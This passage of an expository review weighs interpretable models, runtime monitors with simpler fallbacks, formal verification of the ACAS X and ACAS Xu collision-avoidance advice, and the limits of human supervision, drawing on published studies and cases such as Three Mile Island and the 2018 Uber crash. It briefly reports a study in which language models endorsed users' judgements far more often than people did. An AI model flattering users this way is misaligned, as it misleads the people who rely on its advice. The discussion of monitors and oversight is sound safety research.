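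She also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate. When the data come as a table with meaningful columns, many models often fit them about equally well, and a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. In her best-known example, from criminal justice, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use and that can draw on far more information. Rudin acknowledges that finding such a simple model can take a great deal of computing and specialist knowledge.

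One of her proposals is that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Developers would then have to look for an interpretable model first. The proposal does not cover what they should do when the best interpretable model is less accurate.

A model can be readable without being fully analysable. The pneumonia model comes close to being both, since its curves and charts determine its output for every patient. But these do not show whether the output is right, and engineers still have no specification of the correct risk to compare it with.

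### Complexity that nobody can remove

Some problems may be too complicated for a simple program to solve. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012) define a problem's complexity as that of the simplest version of the application that is still complete and accurate. They conjecture that no program can be less complex than the problem it solves, and call this principle "conservation of complexity". Dividing a program into modules makes each part simpler, but the complexity reappears in the interactions between the modules, much as Parnas had warned.

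In the pneumonia model, for example, each term covers at most two facts about the patient. If the danger of a drug depended jointly on the patient's age, kidney function and other medication, no combination of these terms might be able to represent it accurately. A developer could add terms that cover three facts, but a doctor cannot easily read a chart with three inputs.

The conjecture is difficult to test because, as Wassyng and colleagues admit, nobody knows how to measure either kind of complexity effectively. They use lines of code as a rough guide. The conjecture still allows a great deal of simplification, since many programs are much more complex than their problems require.

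Wassyng and colleagues suggest choosing a smaller problem when a system is too hard to analyse or control. Developers can reduce the number of features, inputs and outputs, relax the timing requirements, or provide a cruder user interface. For instance, an engine adviser could cover only flameouts and hung starts. The pilots would lose some help, but engineers might be able to check every rule. Such cuts need care, because one that Wassyng and colleagues list, removing error handling, could make a system easier to analyse but more dangerous to use.

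Developers can also separate the safety-critical part of a system from the rest. Canadian regulations require nuclear plants to keep safety systems completely separate from reactor control systems. At the Darlington plant in Ontario, the safety systems had tens of thousands of lines of code, while the control system had hundreds of thousands. Wassyng and colleagues argue that verification effort grows exponentially with size, so the smaller system is far more than ten times easier to verify. Separation lets engineers concentrate on the part that must not fail, although it does not reduce the total complexity. Some engineers apply the same idea to heuristic methods by using a simple checker to check the output of a complex algorithm.

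Engineers can now analyse larger programs than when Parnas wrote, when he had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines. Wassyng and colleagues reported that by 2012 engineers could verify "small" systems mathematically, and they put the practical boundary for safety systems at around 100,000 lines. In a later article, Littlewood and Strigini agree that the tools have improved, but complain that nobody collects evidence of how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

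### What simplicity costs in accuracy

If an opaque program is more accurate, choosing a simpler one may lead to more deaths. Suppose that 100,000 patients have a dangerous condition, and that an opaque program misses 2 per cent of them while a readable one misses 3 per cent, or 1,000 more patients. If doctors could inspect the readable program and correct its errors for 400 patients, it would still miss 600 more than the opaque one, and preferring it for its simplicity would be hard to defend.

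Supporters of simplicity can answer that the 2 per cent comes from a test and may not hold in use. If the program had learned something like the asthma rule, its real performance could be much worse than its score. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in test scores, but not to ignore large ones. The case for simplicity therefore depends largely on the size of the difference, which varies with the type of data.

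#### Tables

For tables of measurements, the difference in accuracy between interpretable models and others is often small. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model, similar to the pneumonia model, with seven common machine-learning methods. Across twenty data sets and 68,500 model runs, it found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

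Other results from 2025 are less favourable. *TabArena*, a benchmark by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, ranked the explainable boosting machine, a direct successor to the pneumonia model, above linear models but below the leading opaque methods. The ranking does not show how many extra errors a hospital would see, and many of the differences may be slight. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained on artificial tables, clearly outperformed earlier methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. Rudin's claim about tables was plausible in 2019, but developers now have to check it against stronger opaque methods.

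#### Images and text

A single pixel has no medical meaning, so a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor useful. Researchers usually let a neural network process the image and then make the final step readable. Donnelly and colleagues did this for mammograms in 2024 with AsymMirai, which predicts the risk of breast cancer from differences between the left and right breasts. In predicting cancer within a year, it scored 0.79 on the scale used for the pneumonia models, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, the opaque model they based it on. A radiologist can see which region produced the prediction, but not how the network turned the image into the features it compares.

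The same approach works for classifying texts. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues made a language model classify texts through a layer of named concepts, and its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary models. A reader can see which concepts led to a decision, but the part of the model that detects those concepts remains opaque.

Making an entire language model readable is much harder. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to do this by training small models in which most connections were zero. They could then trace how a model did simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark correctly in computer code. Removing more connections made the models easier to understand but less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable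 beyond tens of millions of active connections, and leading language models have thousands of times as many. A developer who insisted on an analysable system for open-ended work with text would have to give up most of what makes these models useful.

### Readable models can still mislead

A model that is easy to read can still mislead. A doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk may conclude that asthma protects patients, when the lower risk reflects the care they received. Deleting the asthma term may not solve the problem, because if the data also record which patients use an inhaler, a retrained model can learn the same pattern from that, and fewer readers will recognise it.

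In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested how seeing a model's workings affects its users. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see how the model combined its inputs, while others saw only its prediction. Those who could see the workings were better at predicting its output. But they were worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, possibly because the extra detail distracted them.

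The participants were members of the public who looked at each apartment briefly, so the result may not apply to specialists who spend weeks examining a medical model before a hospital adopts it. The result is more relevant to the doctor who later sees one prediction during a short appointment. The specialists can remove an error such as the asthma rule for every patient at once, even if the doctor would never have noticed it.

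## The case for enclosing the algorithm in limits that can be checked

Some engineers leave the algorithm as complex as it is and add a simple check on its outputs. They verify the check and rely on it to stop any output that could kill someone. They do not need to know how the algorithm reaches its answers, as long as no answer outside the limits can take effect.

### Stating how badly a system may perform

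In his study for NASA, Rushby separated an AI program's routine requirements, such as its input format and speed, from its competency requirements, which concern knowledge or skill. He divided the competency requirements into desired and minimum ones. A desired requirement describes how well the program should perform, usually by comparison with human experts. A minimum requirement sets the worst performance allowed. Rushby thought that developers could sometimes state the minimum precisely even when the desired level had to stay vague. People's acceptance of AI for critical work might then depend on showing that a program met its minimum.

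His example was a program that planned how to load army vehicles and equipment into transport aircraft, from which the crew sometimes drop the vehicles by parachute. The best loading plan is hard to define and even harder to recognise. But the aircraft must stay balanced while the crew move each vehicle to the door and drop it, and a separate program can check this by calculating the centre of gravity at every stage.

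The calculation is short. If item *i* weighs *w*<sub>*i*</sub> and sits *x*<sub>*i*</sub> metres behind the empty aircraft's centre of gravity, the loaded aircraft's centre of gravity is at

Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>

where the sums include the aircraft itself, at *x* = 0. Suppose that the aircraft weighs 60 tonnes, its door is 10 metres behind this point, and its centre of gravity may move by at most 0.6 metres either way. It carries one 6-tonne vehicle and two 3-tonne vehicles. Plan A puts the heavy vehicle 4 metres forward and the light ones 2 and 6 metres back. Plan B puts the heavy vehicle 4 metres back and the light ones 2 and 6 metres forward. In both plans, the crew drop the rearmost vehicle first.

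| Stage | Plan A (metres) | Plan B (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles in place | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| First vehicle at the door | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| First vehicle gone | −0.26 | −0.36 |
| Second vehicle at the door | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Second vehicle gone | −0.36 | −0.29 |
| Third vehicle at the door | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Plan A looks better than plan B until the heavy vehicle reaches the door and makes the aircraft dangerously tail-heavy. The checker would reject plan A and pass plan B. If the crew move one vehicle at a time, the centre of gravity stays between its starting and ending values during each move, so checking these few stages covers the whole unloading. An engineer could verify a program this short, whatever method the planner uses. Plan B could pass the check and still be a poor plan, since another might need fewer aircraft.

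### Handing control to a simpler program

Rejecting a loading plan before take-off does little harm, because the planner can produce another. But if a program is controlling something that is already moving, something else must take over when the monitor rejects its commands. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a solution in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), known as the Simplex architecture. He pointed to the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller had a second one behind it, based on the control laws of the older 747. The architecture has four parts:

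- The complex component, such as a neural network, normally controls the system.
- The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and it usually performs less well.
- The monitor compares the system's state, or the next command, with set limits.
- The switching rule determines when the fallback takes control and when the complex component may have it back.

At each step, the monitor reads the sensors and checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe if it took over. If so, the complex component's command goes through. Otherwise, the fallback takes control. Rueß and Burton (2022) explain in *Safe AI* that engineers can build the monitor and the switch by traditional methods, so that safety no longer depends on the AI component.

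The monitor must switch to the fallback well before the system becomes dangerous. Suppose that a neural network controls a chemical reactor that becomes dangerous at 200°C, and that the temperature can rise by at most 2°C a second. The monitor takes a reading every second, and the fallback's cooling valve takes four seconds to open. The temperature could rise by 10°C in those five seconds and by another 6°C before the cooling stopped the rise. If the thermometer may also read 3°C too low, the monitor must switch at 200 − 10 − 6 − 3 = 181°C. Switching at 195°C could be too late to prevent an accident. Grid engineers use the same reasoning to calculate their Last Time To Decide, which expresses the limit as a time.

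Because of this margin, the network could never run the reactor at 188°C, even if the reactor worked most efficiently there. The margin must be much larger when the fallback is a person. An operator who needed 30 seconds to understand an alarm and open the same valve would add 60°C to it, so the monitor would have to switch at 121°C.

### Using AI without depending on it for safety

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that many engineers who try to make AI itself safe are working on a harder problem than they need to. Testing alone cannot provide enough assurance, and nobody can formally verify large neural networks in practice. Engineers who insist on assured AI therefore have to restrict it, and may lose the abilities that made it attractive. But people usually want AI for purposes other than safety, such as efficiency, and can often leave safety to conventional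 technology.

Winther and Fredriksen consider two ways of adding AI to an existing plant. In the first, the plant has an independent safety system, like the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. A monitor returns control to the old controller when the AI is driving the plant towards a shutdown. If the monitor fails, the safety system still works, so bad decisions by the AI lead to lost production rather than deaths. Engineers only have to show that the new parts cannot interfere with the safety system.

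In the second case, the old controller also kept the plant safe, so there is no independent safety system. Engineers must then show that the monitor will switch before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old controller can recover the plant from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Winther and Fredriksen think this is often possible if the plant changes slowly enough. In both cases, the AI can keep learning in operation because the safety argument does not depend on how the AI works.

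The argument is convincing for plants that can shut down safely, but less so for one of its examples. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could use AI for cruise control and leave collision avoidance to simple rules and radar or lidar, which measures distance with a laser. Rueß and Burton use automatic emergency braking to illustrate how hard this separation can be. The car has to identify other vehicles and cyclists and estimate how they are moving, which often takes machine learning. Braking hard without reason can itself cause a crash, so there may be no simple action that is always safe. Rueß and Burton conclude that the Simplex approach suits only a rather small class of systems.

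### Proving where collision-avoidance advice is safe

ACAS X shows what this approach can achieve for an advisory system. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it as a successor to TCAS, the existing collision-avoidance system on airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre.

The developers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process instead of writing rules for when to give each piece of advice. In this model, the next state depends on the present state, the advice and chance. They gave a near collision a large penalty and an alert a small one, because pilots would not accept a system that interrupted them constantly. An optimisation program then calculated the expected score of each piece of advice in each situation and stored the scores in a table. During a flight,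 the computer interpolates between the table's entries and normally gives the advice with the best score. This advice is best on average according to an approximate model, so it is not necessarily safe in every encounter.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues found the table too large to verify directly (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). They used the aircraft's motion to work out where each piece of advice would be safe, and proved the result with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. They then compared the table's advice with these safe regions.

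They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Consider the advice to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If a pilot in level flight responds immediately with an upward acceleration *a*, the height she has gained after *t* seconds is

½*at*<sup>2</sup> until *t* = 25/*a*, and 25*t* − 25<sup>2</sup>/(2*a*) after that.

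Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the pilot accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared. A pilot who obeys the advice will be on or above the curve that this minimum acceleration produces. The advice is therefore safe if the other aircraft is more than 100 feet below the curve whenever it is within 500 feet horizontally.

Suppose the intruder is flying level at the same height, and the two aircraft are approaching head-on at 800 feet a second. The pilot needs about 5.6 seconds to climb 100 feet, so the aircraft must be at least 4,900 feet apart when she receives the advice. If she takes five seconds to respond, they must be at least 8,900 feet apart. The proved regions for a delayed response are even stricter, because they allow for the pilot accelerating in the wrong direction before she responds.

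#### What the comparison found

The researchers checked all 648,591,384,375 points in a development version of the table. Assuming that pilots respond after three seconds, they found that 2.3 per cent of the points were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the safety test but other advice would have passed. At the remaining 97.7 per cent, either the table's advice passed or no available advice did. The 97.7 per cent figure is not a safety rate, because it includes encounters that no advice could be proved to resolve and counts every point equally, although some are much more common in real flights than others.

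In one counterexample, a pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute. An intruder 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet above her is descending at the same rate. If neither changed course, she would be about 1,000 feet above it when they passed. But the table's advice is "do not climb". She levels off, the intruder keeps descending, and about 20 seconds later they pass 67 feet apart vertically. The researchers traced the error mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

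Many counterexamples were less serious, because the researchers had assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever, while ACAS X can revise its advice every second. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) also accepted advice if ACAS X could still correct it in time. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on what they assumed about the pilot's delay and acceleration.

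In one of these, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet above the pilot and descending faster. ACAS X advises her to maintain her descent. Under the assumed delays, she could not then get clear of the intruder even by following the strongest later advice to descend, and it would be too late to climb. An immediate instruction to climb would have avoided the near collision.

The proofs assume that the aircraft do not turn, the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed, the pilot obeys in time, and the computer knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly. The researchers also checked the advice only at the table's points, although ACAS X usually interpolates between them. Interpolation can produce advice that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points.

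Jeannin and colleagues suggested using the safe regions during flight as well. A runtime monitor could check each piece of advice, including interpolated advice, before the pilot received it, and replace it if it fell outside the safe region. The monitor's guarantee would still hold only in encounters that met the assumptions.

#### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of advice took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the advice in a few megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that could prove properties of these networks. Each network has 300 units, and each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. This gives up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations to consider, but the solver examines a unit's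 two cases separately only when it has to.

One property required a network to advise a strong right turn whenever an intruder was near and approaching from the left. The solver proved several such properties for every input in a stated range. It found counterexamples to others and ran out of time on a few.

A proof of this kind covers the advice at one moment, but a collision depends on a whole series of turns. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed complete encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice and an intruder that flew straight, and still found some that ended in a collision. Proving that a network gives sensible advice in selected situations therefore does not show that it keeps aircraft apart.

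#### Progress since then

RTCA, which develops American aviation standards, published a standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018. The counterexamples come from an earlier version, so they do not show how often the finished system gives bad advice.

Later proofs have relaxed some of the assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats an encounter as a game between two players, so the intruder can make its own decisions instead of holding a fixed course. Solvers have also become much faster, and researchers now use the ACAS Xu networks as a standard test for them.

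*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) revisits a practical problem with using the original safe regions in flight. The formula that is easiest to prove refers to every future moment of the encounter, so an aircraft's computer cannot evaluate it quickly enough. Jeannin and colleagues had therefore written a second formula that a computer can evaluate directly, and proved the two equivalent. None of these results covers the complete system, with imperfect sensors, several aircraft and pilots who respond late or not at all.

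### Harms that no simple limit can exclude

A checker is useful when recognising an unacceptable answer is much easier than finding a good one. That is true of loading plans, but not of most diagnoses. Suppose a program examines 1,000 scans, ten of which show a tumour, and misses one of the ten. "No tumour" is a valid output and the right answer for the other 990 scans. A checker could reject blurred images or reports with missing fields, but to find the missed tumour it would have to examine the scan itself, which would make it another diagnostic program, as unproven as the first.

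Treatment is easier to limit than diagnosis. A simple monitor could block any dose above the maximum for a patient's weight, even if it could not tell whether the patient needed the drug. It would protect patients from overdoses but not from treatment for the wrong disease.

A monitor can also fail together with the algorithm. In the loading example, suppose the cargo list gives the weight of the last vehicle in plan B as 3 tonnes when it is 6. The planner and the checker both use the list, so the checker passes the plan. When the vehicle reaches the door, the centre of gravity moves back by 0.91 metres, as it did in plan A. Weighing the vehicles would reveal the error, but verifying the checker's code would not.

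Sometimes the limits are wrong for the circumstances. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues discuss surge, a disturbance of the airflow that can destroy a jet engine. In their example, the control objective is to keep the engine 6.6 per cent away from surge in normal flight, but only 1 per cent away when the pilot needs all the available thrust to avoid a collision. A monitor that always enforced the normal limit could protect the engine but deny the pilot the thrust needed to avoid the collision.

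One proposal is software that assesses risks during the flight and adjusts the limits. This could help in an emergency, but a faulty sensor might cause the software to set the wrong limits, and a sudden change of limits could disturb the engine. Engineers would also have to verify the software, which is much more complicated than a fixed rule.

### The cost of blocking too much

A monitor that blocks every output is safe but useless. Real monitors often block good outputs too, because engineers set cautious limits when they cannot calculate exactly which outputs are dangerous. Winther and Fredriksen accept that a monitor will discard any output it cannot approve, even one better than the fallback's.

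Suppose a grid adviser makes 1,000 recommendations a day, two of which are dangerous, and the monitor blocks both along with 5 per cent of the rest. Controllers would see about 52 blocked recommendations a day, and only one in 26 would be dangerous. They would soon press for looser limits or a way to override the monitor. If engineers could cut the false blocks to 0.5 per cent, controllers would see about seven blocked recommendations a day, two of them dangerous.

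The ACAS X work shows that more precise limits can spare pilots unnecessary instructions. If a monitor had enforced the first set of safe regions, it would have replaced advice at billions of points, including many where ACAS X could have waited and corrected its advice later. Allowing for later corrections removed most of these cases, but it required a more complicated model and longer proofs.

### What is left for the supervisor

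Winther and Fredriksen leave the interaction between people and AI out of their argument, but people still have to choose the limits and decide which harms those limits must cover. During operation, someone also has to judge the advice that passes, because a balanced loading plan may still drop the most urgently needed vehicle last.

Someone also has to notice when the assumptions behind the limits no longer hold. A vehicle may look heavier than the cargo list suggests, for example. This is difficult if the supervisor knows only that a monitor has approved the advice. She needs to know what the monitor checked and which data it used.

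In aviation, the fallback is often a person too. Alves and colleagues explain that current safety assurance relies on automated functions handing authority to the pilot when something goes wrong. As in the reactor example, this works only if the handover comes early enough. A pilot who has five seconds to respond to ACAS X has almost no time to check its advice, and the proofs apply only if she follows it.

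A monitor also changes which errors reach the supervisor. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that 12 of these break a checkable limit while eight look normal. Without a monitor, a supervisor might catch 11 of the 12 and four of the eight, missing five. With a monitor that blocks all 12, she would still miss four. Her catch rate would fall from 75 to 50 per cent, although she was just as careful, and the monitor would have stopped only one error that she would have missed.

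## The case against treating human supervision as a proven safeguard

Even with a perfect monitor, the supervisor still has to catch wrong advice that looks normal. Sceptics object to safety arguments that assume she will. Most would keep her, but they want engineers to treat her like any other safety device and rely on her only after tests have shown how often she catches errors.

### The ironies of automation

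In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at industrial plants where computers control the process and people take over when something goes wrong. Designers who distrust operators automate everything they can and leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operators therefore get the rare, hard cases and lose the everyday work that would have kept them in practice.

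An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. She also takes over only when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual. She may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own correction.

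An operator's knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over in an emergency has no time for this.

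Watching for faults is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little was happening on it. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

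Her most radical point was that checking the computer may be impossible in principle. A company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot repeat the calculations in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the two disagree. This argument goes too far for loading plans, which are easy to check, but it is much more convincing for diagnosis.

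The ironies are conclusions that Bainbridge drew from experiments on attention and control skills, not results that the experiments measured. They also fit automatic control better than advice, because a doctor who gets a recommendation with each patient still makes decisions all day. But Bainbridge thought that people who follow advice react more slowly and get no practice in working out what to do. She also reported a study in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer was extra work.

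She suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or training them on simulators. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow and work at a speed they can keep up with, even if this is less efficient. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

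### Relying on the aid completely or ignoring it

In 1988, Rushby recorded folklore suggesting that few people check advice at all. He remarked that when users follow a decision aid completely, it is in effect an autonomous system with a person carrying out its commands. Users who ignore the aid decide as they would have without it.

Rushby gave no data for this claim, and a case in his own study does not fit it. The expert system that configured VAX computers passed its acceptance tests and went into routine use. A year later, a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40 to 50 per cent of them. Because he found so much to change, he had much more reason to keep looking than a reviewer who finds one error a year.

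The folklore also makes supervision harder to measure. Suppose that an engine adviser gives 1,000 diagnoses, 20 of them wrong, and that half the pilots always obey it while the other half always ignore it. If each group receives 10 of the wrong diagnoses, and the pilots who ignore the adviser diagnose those 10 cases correctly themselves, the catch rate is 50 per cent. The airline might conclude that its pilots are moderately vigilant, even though none of them checked the adviser's diagnoses.

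### How supervision can excuse a bad tool

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can harm the public they are meant to protect. An agency that would never let a flawed program decide alone may adopt it once a person has to review the output, even if nobody has shown that the reviewer can correct its errors. The rule then legitimises a tool the agency should not be using and directs attention to the reviewer instead of the vendor and the agency's leaders.

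Suppose a hospital's doctors make 12 dangerous mistakes in 1,000 cases without help. A diagnostic program makes 20 on its own, and doctors who supervise it let 15 of these through and add none. Patients are then less safe than they were before the hospital bought the program, but a manager who compares only 15 with 20 will conclude that supervision works.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned supervision works. The public would then have a democratic say in the decision. Several governments already required assessments of an algorithm's accuracy and fairness, but Green wants a stricter standard for deciding whether to use it.

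He was writing about government decisions. For an engine adviser or a medical aid, a safety regulator would probably have to do much of the reviewing. The requirement would also delay useful tools, since it takes time to test supervisors as well as software. The delay does more harm where people manage poorly without the tool.

### The moral crumple zone

Supporters of advisory systems see an advantage in having a person who can be held accountable for the decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how that person can be blamed for an accident over which she had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

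One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission acknowledged systemic problems but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Yet the operators had cut back the emergency cooling because their instruments gave misleading readings. Two days earlier, maintenance workers had left valves closed after a test, and nothing in the control room showed this. Managers had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money, and had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

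Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the public account concentrated on them and neglected the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it. She finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. These are case studies, so they show that blame can fall this way but not how often it does. Such blame is unfair, and it also harms safety, because a company that has dismissed a careless operator may see no need to replace a misleading display.

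### A formal account of the person's role

Rules that call for a "human in the loop" rarely specify what the person must be able to do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses oracle machines, an idea from the theory of computation, to distinguish the roles a person could have. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with whatever answer it receives. In this model, the developers write the program and the supervisor answers the questions. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. The supervisor may also be able to stop the program, but this does not count as an answer.

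The arrangement is trivial monitoring if the program sends the human no real queries. It is endpoint action if the program sends exactly one query and outputs the answer, which corresponds to a many-one reduction in mathematics. It is involved interaction if the program sends more than one query, perhaps with no fixed limit, which corresponds to a Turing reduction. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the three with a route planner and expect each to fail in different ways.

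| Arrangement | What the driver can do | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Accept or reject a single route | The driver stops paying attention or lacks the confidence to reject the route |
| Endpoint action | Choose one of several finished routes | The display is confusing, or the driver has too little time to compare routes |
| Involved interaction | Help decide when to travel, where to stop and what to give priority | The driver tires, the roles are unclear, or many small answers hardly change the route |

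Supervision of an advisory system can be trivial monitoring in this sense. A grid controller who may only approve or refuse a recommendation could prevent a blackout by refusing, but she cannot substitute a better action. If she can reduce a generator's output instead, she has endpoint action.

The mathematics does not account for the limits of human attention. Twenty yes-or-no questions can lead to the same set of outcomes as one choice from 2<sup>20</sup> options, but nobody could read a list of a million options. A supervision arrangement may also work differently in practice than on paper. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied scores to lenders, who made the final decision. Chiodo and colleagues classify this as a weak form of endpoint action, but say that the courts treated it as trivial monitoring.

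#### The Uber crash

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver could brake or take the wheel but had no other influence on the car's decisions, so Chiodo and colleagues classify the arrangement as trivial monitoring. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver had been looking down for the previous six seconds, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

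Chiodo and colleagues sort the causes of such failures into the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures, and find all five in this case. They add that legal liability fell on the driver, not Uber, which makes her a clear example of a moral crumple zone. A driver who was watching the road might have stopped in time, and 19 minutes is less than the half hour that Bainbridge mentioned. But the warning came too late for this driver to make up for her lapse.

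#### Responsibility and explanation

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the program is doing, but they claim that it has an unavoidable drawback. If a controller approves one finished plan, everyone can see what she contributed, but not how the program arrived at the plan. If she answers 20 questions along the way, the process is easier to explain, but it is harder to determine which answer or program step caused any harm.

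They argue for this trade-off in words and do not prove it from their definitions. Good records could make the trade-off less severe. Investigators could rerun the program 20 times, changing one answer each time, to see which answers mattered. They still would not know how the controller would have answered later questions if she had answered earlier ones differently, and the harm might have required a particular combination of answers. A single approval identifies who approved the plan, but responsibility is less clear than it seems because she may have had no way of knowing that the plan was wrong.

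Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts look to British asbestos law when no one can trace the cause of a harm. Some workers developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused it. The courts made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. A similar rule could divide liability between a supervisor and a software company, although there is no obvious equivalent of exposure to measure.

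### Supervision in name only

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that supervision can remain on an organisation's charts after the supervisors have lost the time, evidence or authority to do it. They use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between people's reliance on a system and the reliance that independent evidence justifies. Suppose a medical aid gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 cases and a doctor uses it 1,000 times a year. She has a 37 per cent chance of receiving no dangerous advice all year. Even when she does receive some, she will learn from it only if somebody discovers the error.

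Kasneci and Kasneci present their article as a perspective rather than new evidence. They cite experiments in which people accepted wrong recommendations, but they only hypothesize that calibration debt grows steadily and, more seriously, that AI systems weaken people's ability to notice and correct mistakes. Bainbridge's reasoning suggests that this danger would be greatest with AI agents, which carry out whole tasks and leave people little of the work that teaches them to recognize errors. Researchers have measured deskilling with some medical aids, but those results do not show what happens to people who supervise agents.

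Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, suspects that skills may also decline because colleagues talk to each other less. Professionals learn partly by asking for advice and hearing criticism, and a program that sounds certain may make them less inclined to do either. She cites a study which found that leading language models endorsed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and that users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them. Her further claim, that agreeable programs isolate professionals who then supervise badly, is an argument rather than a measured result.

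### The defenders' reply

Defenders of supervision acknowledge many of these failures but blame them on poor design. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that badly designed supervision can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They define oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation chooses, trains and equips particular people.

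They also spread supervision over several people. In their example, a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist checks its findings on each patient, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the program's accuracy. An audit that comes too late for one patient may still protect later ones. Much of Bainbridge's evidence concerns a lone operator at a control panel, so it counts less against this kind of arrangement.

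Defenders can add that supervision that catches some mistakes is better than none. In the hospital example, removing the doctors would raise the number of dangerous mistakes from 15 to 20. That is a good reason to keep the doctors if the hospital keeps the program, but Green would still ask why the hospital gave up an arrangement with only 12, and engineers still wouldn't know how much to rely on the doctors. Until the hospital has measured what the doctors catch, it can keep them and still require the program to be safe enough without them.

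If defenders of human supervision blame every failure on poor design, no failure could count as evidence against supervision itself. They need to specify what a good design is before anyone tests it.

### What would change their minds

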